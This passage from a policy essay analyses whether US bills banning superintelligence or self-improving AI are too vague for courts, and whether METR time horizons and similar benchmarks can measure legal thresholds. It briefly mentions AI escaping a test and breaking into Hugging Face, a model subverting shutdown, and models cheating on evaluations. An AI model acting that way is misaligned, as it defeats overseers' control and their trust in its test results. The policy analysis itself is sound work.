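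"Reasonable care" is the vaguest of these terms, although courts use it every day. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose properly sealing off a test costs $300,000 and a breakout would do $5 million of damage. Skipping the precaution is careless if the chance of a breakout is 10%, because the expected damage is $500,000, but reasonable if the chance is 2%, because the expected damage is then only $100,000. Before this summer's incidents, few people could have given a good reason for choosing either estimate of the chance.

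AI developers also don't yet share standards of care that a court could borrow, as Cotra points out. A claim could still succeed without them. In another case, Hand's court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though most tugs at the time had none either. A court could likewise find that the whole AI industry tests its agents carelessly. But the tugboat judgment came in 1932, four years after the storm. If a court took as long over the Hugging Face break-in, it would rule in 2030, and the industry might have abandoned the testing method at issue years earlier.

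## Whether courts could apply these definitions

A jury that misreads "greatly accelerate" could send an engineer to prison for up to 20 years, whereas misreading "reasonable care" can cost a company money. American judges allow less vagueness in criminal laws than in most others, and sometimes strike down criminal laws that are too vague. People who favor bans, thresholds or rules on conduct disagree first about how vague a law can be, and past cases partly settle that question.

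### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Under the Fifth Amendment, the federal government cannot take away anyone's liberty without due process of law. A criminal law violates this guarantee if ordinary people can't tell what it punishes, or if it gives so little guidance that officials can enforce it however they like.

The most useful recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a felon, which normally carried at most ten years in prison. He got 15 because the trial judge counted his earlier conviction for possessing a short-barreled shotgun as a "violent felony". Fifteen years was the minimum for someone with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offenses. The definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes using explosives, and any other felony whose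 conduct created a "serious potential risk" of injuring someone else.

Earlier rulings required judges to ignore what the defendant had done and imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime. Judges had no reliable way to do this, since an ordinary burglar might enter an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. They then had to decide how much risk was enough for the clause to apply. The Court said that each uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but together they left judges guessing. It had tried to interpret the clause in four cases since 2007, and lower courts still disagreed about what question to ask.

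The government argued that some crimes were obviously dangerous, even if others were open to doubt. The Court answered that a vague law is invalid even if it clearly covers a few cases. In 1921 it had struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have broken it. But the Court generally accepted phrases like "substantial risk" if a jury applies them to what a particular person did.

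In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar clause that the government had used to order the deportation of a permanent resident with two burglary convictions. Deportation is civil, but the majority applied the test for criminal laws because the penalty is so severe. A company facing dissolution under the Sanders bill might ask for the same test, but its claim would be weaker because dissolution is a less severe penalty than deportation.

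### The looser test for business regulation

The leading case on vague laws that regulate businesses, *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), concerned an Illinois village that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers challenged the rule before the village had enforced it, and lost. The Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the law before they act and can often ask an official what it means. It also tolerates more vagueness when the penalty is civil, because a mistake does less damage.

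Most rules a regulator would impose on AI companies should pass this test, probably including the FRONTIER Act's very vague "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Rules on conduct are also more likely to pass, because a jury applies them to something that has already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. The bans in the Sanders bill are aimed mainly at businesses, but they carry prison terms, so a court would almost certainly apply the stricter test.

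### A law against drugs "substantially similar" to listed ones

Supporters of a loosely worded ban can point to the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, a vague criminal law that has lasted 40 years. Federal law lists banned drugs, and chemists used to change a few atoms in a listed drug and sell the result legally. So Congress extended the ban to substances meant for human consumption whose chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists. Prosecutors generally also have to show that the substance has a similar effect on the nervous system, or that the seller claimed or intended it to.

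Stephen McFadden sold powders called "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia for $15 a gram and compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some packets were labeled as not containing certain banned drugs or their analogues. At trial, the defense's expert disputed the government experts' methods, but the jury convicted him on all nine counts. According to Midpage's *United States v. Stephen McFadden*, he got 33 months in prison, and the appeals court relied partly on diagrams of the chemicals in rejecting his argument that the law was too vague to apply to him.

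The Supreme Court considered what McFadden had to know to be guilty. In its 2015 opinion, which FindLaw reprints, it set aside the appeals court's judgment because the jury instructions had required too little knowledge. Prosecutors must prove either that a seller knew the substance was a controlled one, even if he didn't know which, or that he knew the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act. McFadden argued that the law would be too vague without a stricter knowledge requirement. The Court replied that the statute was clear on this point, and that requiring a guilty state of mind reduces vagueness anyway.

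The act has survived, but it is still unclear. In 1992, a federal judge in Colorado found it too vague to apply to one drug because chemists could not agree whether that drug resembled a banned one. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), a brief supporting McFadden, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers complained that appeals courts used markedly different tests of similarity and that scientists had no consensus on it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024) asked the Supreme Court to consider the phrase 38 years after Congress wrote it.

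The comparison gives the Sanders bill limited support, because a chemist can compare the structures of two molecules, but there is no known superintelligence to compare a new model with. The act would be a better precedent for a law that named particular existing models and also covered any model "substantially similar" to them in ability.

### What a mental state can't cure

The Sanders bill requires at least recklessness, which protects an engineer who had no idea that a model could do AI research. That requirement gives much less protection to an engineer who knows what the model can do but not whether a court will call the effect "great". By the reasoning in *McFadden*, knowing the facts is enough to meet the requirement, even for someone who doesn't know that the law covers those facts.

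Chief Justice John Roberts objected to that part of the opinion and asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan or hydrocodone, is a controlled substance. People take both recreationally, but only hydrocodone is controlled. Anyone can look that up, but an engineer would have no way to look up whether speeding up research by 70% counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

### "Could lead to" superintelligence

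Reason reports that the bill attaches the words "could lead to" to its list of six precursor traits. A prosecutor would argue that the six traits are the whole definition. The jury would then decide whether a real model can, for example, subvert a shutdown command, without having to predict where that might lead. When a law has two plausible readings, judges usually prefer the one that keeps it constitutional, so this argument has a good chance of succeeding.

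If the six traits are only examples, the clause looks much like the one in *Johnson*. A jury would have to imagine a chain of future events, decide how likely it had to be, and then decide whether the resulting machine was a superintelligence. The examples wouldn't help much, because bluffing at poker and designing a nerve agent have little in common. Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote *Johnson*, made the same complaint about the list of violent crimes in that case. He wrote that "shades of red" is clear on its own but becomes confusing when it follows "fire-engine red, light pink, maroon, navy blue".

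The drafters could fix this by deleting "could lead to" and writing that a precursor characteristic "means only" the six traits, though some of those traits need narrowing too. They could instead require a closer causal link. For example, an amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June covers disruption to critical infrastructure that is "reasonably likely to result in" significant harm to security or public health. That wording excludes far-fetched chains of events, but it suits power cuts better than superintelligence because experts have seen many power cuts and can say what usually follows.

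### "Greatly accelerate" AI research

This phrase has the best chance of surviving as written. Juries often decide whether a risk was substantial or a delay unreasonable, and "greatly" is no vaguer than those words. The prosecutor could also present witnesses and company records about a real model. *Reason* adds that the bill also covers systems that can "automate" research, a word that "needs no adverb".

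A defense lawyer would focus instead on the word *capacity*, because the bill bans the capacity to accelerate research. The same model might speed up work a great deal at a company with 100,000 chips and hardly at all for a student with one chip. To judge its capacity, the jury would have to imagine an ordinary laboratory using it, and *Johnson* was about the problems with imagining an ordinary case. The bill also apparently gives no baseline for measuring acceleration. A model might make research 70% faster than it would be without AI, but only 5% faster than it was with last year's model.

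A safer version would cover a system only if its developer's use of it "at least doubles" the pace of the developer's research compared with working without AI, measured by a method that the new department has published. Prosecutors might find this hard to prove, since METR's reasonable methods gave estimates of Anthropic's overall pace ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times what it would otherwise be. But in *United States v. Williams* (2008) the Court explained that a law is vague if it is unclear which fact would make a person guilty, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. Under the narrower wording, a defendant might be acquitted because the measurements are uncertain, but a court wouldn't strike down the law for that reason.

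### "Most domains or tasks"

"Most" means more than half, so it improves on the "broad range" in Sanders and Casar's earlier summary. A company that built a machine better than every expert at nearly everything could hardly claim that it didn't know the law applied to it. It would also have to deal with *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers can't challenge it as vague for others. That rule is hard to reconcile with *Johnson*'s treatment of clear cases, and judges would have to choose between them.

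But nobody has said which tasks make up the total. The imaginary system that beats people at 70 of 100 tasks scores 90% once its testers split mathematics into specialties. Reporters who covered the bill also described the definition differently. Stan wrote of beating people in "most domains or tasks", Roll Call of exceeding human cognition "across domains", and Cappelletti of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", with no mention of breadth. Reporters shorten things, so this is weak evidence of confusion, but a defense lawyer would cite the differences.

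Without a list of tasks, judges would have to invent one. In *Johnson*, the Court quoted a lower-court judge who asked how to identify an ordinary crime: "A survey? Expert evidence? Google? Gut instinct?" Judges would face the same questions in choosing the tasks, so this phrase seems the most likely of the three to be struck down.

A definition of superintelligence would probably survive in court if it covered only systems that beat the best human score on at least 90% of the tasks on a list that the department had to publish a year in advance. But a company could avoid the definition by deliberately leaving its model below the best human score on 11% of the tasks. That loophole may be acceptable in a bill that also requires companies to get approval before release, because the department could still refuse to approve the model.

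### Who has the last word on an agency's definition

These narrower wordings leave a method or a list to the department, and the courts have recently changed how they treat an agency's choices. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges accepted any reasonable reading that an agency gave to an ambiguous statute it administered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They can still learn from the agency's reasoning, but they don't have to accept it.

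Suppose Congress bans systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research, and the department issues a rule that "greatly" means by 50%. A judge would now ask whether 50% is the best reading of "greatly", and could not find the answer in a dictionary. If the statute instead covered systems that accelerate research "by at least a percentage that the Secretary sets by rule", Congress would have given the Secretary the choice, which *Loper Bright* allows. The judge would then check only that the Secretary had stayed within the statute's limits and reasoned sensibly. The bill on monitoring self-improving AI works this way, since it covers frontier systems "as determined by the Director".

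Agencies have less freedom with criminal laws. In June 2024 the Court threw out a rule that treated bump stocks, which let a rifle fire very quickly, as machine guns, because it found that they didn't fit Congress's definition. But Congress can expressly delegate some decisions to an agency even in criminal law. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Court unanimously upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily add new drugs to the banned list, although people could go to prison for selling them. Congress had specified when the Attorney General could add a drug and what to consider. A ban on superintelligence could let the department publish the list of tasks on similar terms, so engineers could read it before they started training.

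### How "gain-of-function" kept changing

Even an agency with the authority to define a term can define it badly. The closest precedent is US policy on gain-of-function research, because officials had to define a dangerous kind of research while the field was still developing. Gain-of-function research usually means experiments that give a virus or bacterium a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily.

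| Policy | What it covered | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 funding pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air, in mammals | It caught useful work on MERS and missed other viruses |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced versions of germs likely to spread uncontrollably and make many people seriously ill | It caught very few projects |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of germs and experiments | A new order overtook it the day before it was due to take effect |
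| 2025 executive order | Work on any infectious agent or toxin that has one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant societal consequences" | It caught studies of tuberculosis |

The 2014 pause stopped about 20 projects. Some aimed to adapt the MERS virus to mice, a step researchers needed to test treatments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let several of these projects resume within months. Many virologists called the definition too broad, while other scientists wanted the riskiest experiments to stop for good.

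The 2017 definition had the opposite fault. American money had paid for experiments in Wuhan that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and some of the resulting viruses made specially bred mice sicker than the original virus did. The NIH decided the work fell outside the definition because nobody had shown that those bat viruses could infect people. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then a senior NIH official, argued angrily at Senate hearings about whether the United States had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Paul used the phrase in its broad, ordinary sense and Fauci used it in the policy's narrow one, so they could have agreed on every fact about the experiments and still given opposite answers.

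President Trump's order of May 2025 returned to broader wording, and its "could result in" is as loose as the "could lead to" in the Sanders bill. That summer the NIH moved to suspend dozens of projects, including work on drug resistance in tuberculosis. Researchers objected that they study resistance to find drugs that overcome it. The order gave the White House until early September 2025 to write a more detailed policy, but the White House missed the deadline.

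This history is good evidence of how hard it is to draft a definition. Officials went through four in 11 years, even though virologists can test whether a virus spreads between ferrets. The history is much weaker evidence of what a court would accept, because the definitions mostly set conditions on grants. The Supreme Court held in *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998) that the government may be vaguer when it gives out money than when it punishes people. The NIH could also let a MERS project go ahead by sending a letter, whereas a scientist facing prosecution under a criminal ban would need a prosecutor, a judge or Congress to intervene.

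Supporters of a regulator can fairly say that an agency corrected its mistakes faster than Congress would have. But the definition narrowed and widened in response to politics as well as evidence, and a Department of Artificial Intelligence would face the same political pressure each time a new president appointed its secretary.

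## Whether the thresholds can be measured before they are crossed

A court could apply a definition such as "beats the best human score on 90% of the tasks on a published list", but somebody would first have to run the tasks. Under a ban on development, they would have to do so early enough to act on the results. A company can calculate training compute before training starts, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A definition based on what a system can do is therefore only as useful as the tests used to apply it.

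### Exams with known answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. In the January 2025 paper that introduced it, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. Most of the improvement is probably real, but the comparison overstates it somewhat, because the new model could use tools and because the exam's makers had removed questions that earlier models could answer, which kept the first scores low.

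Even a score of 100% would not establish superintelligence. Someone already knew the answer to each question, so a perfect score would mean that the model had matched many specialists on questions they could answer, which no single person could do. But if a law's threshold is that a machine greatly exceeds the best expert in each field, testers need questions that the expert can't answer, and they have no answer key for those.

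Scores on the exam are also approaching the maximum. Two models that both score 97% may differ a great deal on harder problems, but the exam can't show this. Its makers have issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68% on that set when Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measured it in October.

### A checklist of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its mental skills. It tests for this with adapted versions of the tests psychologists give to people. Ten domains count for 10% each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5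 (2025) scored a little under 60%. Companies have since released much stronger models.

A law that applied to any system scoring 90% would cover one with perfect marks in nine domains and no ability to store memories. It would not cover one that scored 89% in every domain, although that system might be far more useful as an independent worker. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging because strength in one domain can hide a complete absence of ability in another. The example is realistic. Many models of the time scored zero on storing memories and used long inputs or outside databases to make up for it, according to *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025).

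*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also notes that the definition leaves unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it. The larger problem for a law on superintelligence is that the scale can't distinguish a machine that outperformed every living expert from one that only equaled a good graduate, because both would score 100%.

### METR's time horizon

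METR's main measure, the time horizon, has no fixed maximum. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and estimates the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can work alone, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who already knows the work might need much less time.

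METR's formula for a model's chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, a model succeeds on half of 12-hour tasks and on 80% of tasks that take about 1.2 hours. Those are roughly the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026.

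A statute that mentioned "eight-hour tasks" would therefore have to state the required success rate. Opus 4.6 would be over that limit at 50% and far under it at 80%. The right rate depends on the danger. A 50% success rate is too low for a system running a pharmacy, but high enough to make a burglar a serious problem.

### A limit at four times today's level

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

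Suppose Congress wanted to leave companies plenty of room and set a limit at four times today's level, or 108 hours. That is two doublings, so at the current pace the best public model would pass it in 7.2 months. The last column shows a doubling time of seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025.

| Limit | Length of task | Passed after, at 3.6 months per doubling | Passed after, at 7 months per doubling |
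|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times today's level | 108 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 270 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 2,700 hours | 24 months | 47 months |

The FRONTIER Act would give its new office 180 days to write each of its main rules. Horizons would roughly triple in that time. S. 2938 allows 360 days just to recommend a permanent system to Congress, and horizons would grow almost tenfold by then. A legislature could save time by deciding in advance what happens when a model crosses the threshold, so that officials would only have to test the model.

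The pace could change, and forecasts have been unreliable. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess was much too low. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

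### The same model on both sides of a line

Testers know how fast models are improving better than they know how capable any one model is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR hired were unusually fast or slow, the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

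That is awkward for a statute, because a legal limit applies to the level. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set took eight hours or more, so the estimates for the strongest models depended on a few long tasks (METR, 2026). For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) also analyzed the same model's results in other ways, and whether the model exceeded a ten-hour limit would have depended on the analysis used.

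| What the testers count | Estimated horizon | Over a ten-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12 hours | Yes |
| Only tasks whose details are not public | 7.2 hours | No |
| All tasks, with its failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | No |

The last row is strange, because a model that made fewer mistakes on easy tasks would get a shorter horizon. This happens because the formula fits one curve to all the results. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which lengthens the horizon. A developer could in principle get under a legal limit on the horizon by making its model better at easy tasks.

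Multiples of the horizon can mislead as well. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of two to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A limit at "four times today's level" might be a large or small step in ability, depending on today's level.

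Some models also cheat on tests, and METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to do so.

Longer tasks would help with some of this, but they are expensive. If METR wanted 50 tasks of 108 hours and two people to try each, it would need 10,800 hours of expert work, which would cost over $1 million at $100 an hour. Each attempt would take a person nearly three weeks, and some would fail. The cost would double each time the horizon doubled. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. METR's March analysis suggested that four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. For a task estimated at 108 hours, that range is 27 to 432 hours.

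### Work that is hard to score

The full title of the November report by Kinniment and colleagues adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This is partly because of expense and partly because some work needs human judgment. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to read a research proposal to decide whether it is good, and two readers may disagree.

METR has begun to include work of this kind. It asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the best recent test designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every design was clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends in such work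 will remain hard to establish because there are so few tasks.

Other evidence suggests that easy-to-score tasks make AI look more capable than it is at ordinary work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

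*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports the largest gap, using figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a similar Google document. Models succeeded 80% of the time on employee-assigned tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The true gap is probably smaller, since nobody could complete some of the real assignments. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect worker would never reach 80%.

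People at AI companies still choose the research problems and decide which results to trust, so the judgment this takes is the ability that matters most for a closed loop. It is also the ability that the tests measure worst, which is a serious weakness for a law on recursive self-improvement. A regulator who looked only at time horizons might announce that AI could run a laboratory years before it was able to. Or the regulator might get used to dismissing high scores and miss a model that had acquired good judgment.

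### Models that outsiders can't test

METR publishes time horizons only for public models, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A company may use a stronger model internally for months. Even when METR has access to a model, testing it typically takes one to two weeks, and the result depends partly on the tools the testers connect to it. A model that tested below a limit could later exceed it with better tools and no further training.

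A law could require access, as S. 2938 does. But a ban would give companies, which now like to report high scores, a reason to prefer low ones. They could get low scores by testing the model with poor tools or too little time for each task, so inspectors would have to look for the model's best performance themselves.

Anthropic's own limit, a doubled rate of progress, is the closest thing to a real test of such a threshold. In November 2026, METR published figures covering the previous 12 months, so if Cotra is right that the company had already crossed the limit, outsiders learned of it afterwards.

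### An early line or an arbitrary one

Some people conclude that the line should be low, to leave a margin for testing errors and slow governments. Suppose officials think the danger begins when a system can do tasks that would take a person 2,000 hours, or about a working year. They need a year to act once a model crosses the line, and the length of tasks that models can do grows tenfold in that time. The test may also give a figure that is 2.3 times too low. The line should then be 2,000 ÷ (10 × 2.3), or about 87 hours, which public models would reach in roughly six months.

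Fast progress strengthens this argument. At the present pace, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes when a model crosses the threshold by only about four months. A regulator who acted four months early would impose some unnecessary burdens, but only for a short time.

Opponents argue that such a line would be arbitrary, and the weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that danger begins at 2,000 hours. If it begins at 200, the line should be at about nine hours, which public models have already passed. If the danger depends on judgment or access to weapons, no number of hours is right. Supporters can reply that a speed limit of 55 mph is also arbitrary, since 56 would work about as well. But crashes at higher speeds reliably do more damage, and nobody has yet established a similar link between time horizons and harm.

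Researchers could look for that link by recording each model's scores before release and then tracking what it did over the next year, including how much it sped up research and whether it broke into any computer systems. If trouble began at about the same score in models from several companies, that would justify setting the threshold somewhat below that score. If models with equal scores behaved very differently, the critics would be right about that measure, and lowering the threshold would not fix the problem.

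Two other checks would be quicker. Several teams could test the same unreleased model without seeing each other's results. If they disagreed about whether it had crossed the threshold, prosecutors could hardly rely on the test. Companies could also give a regulator their expected scores before each training run. A ban on developing a capability makes sense only if those predictions are fairly accurate, because otherwise a company would learn only after training that it had broken the law.
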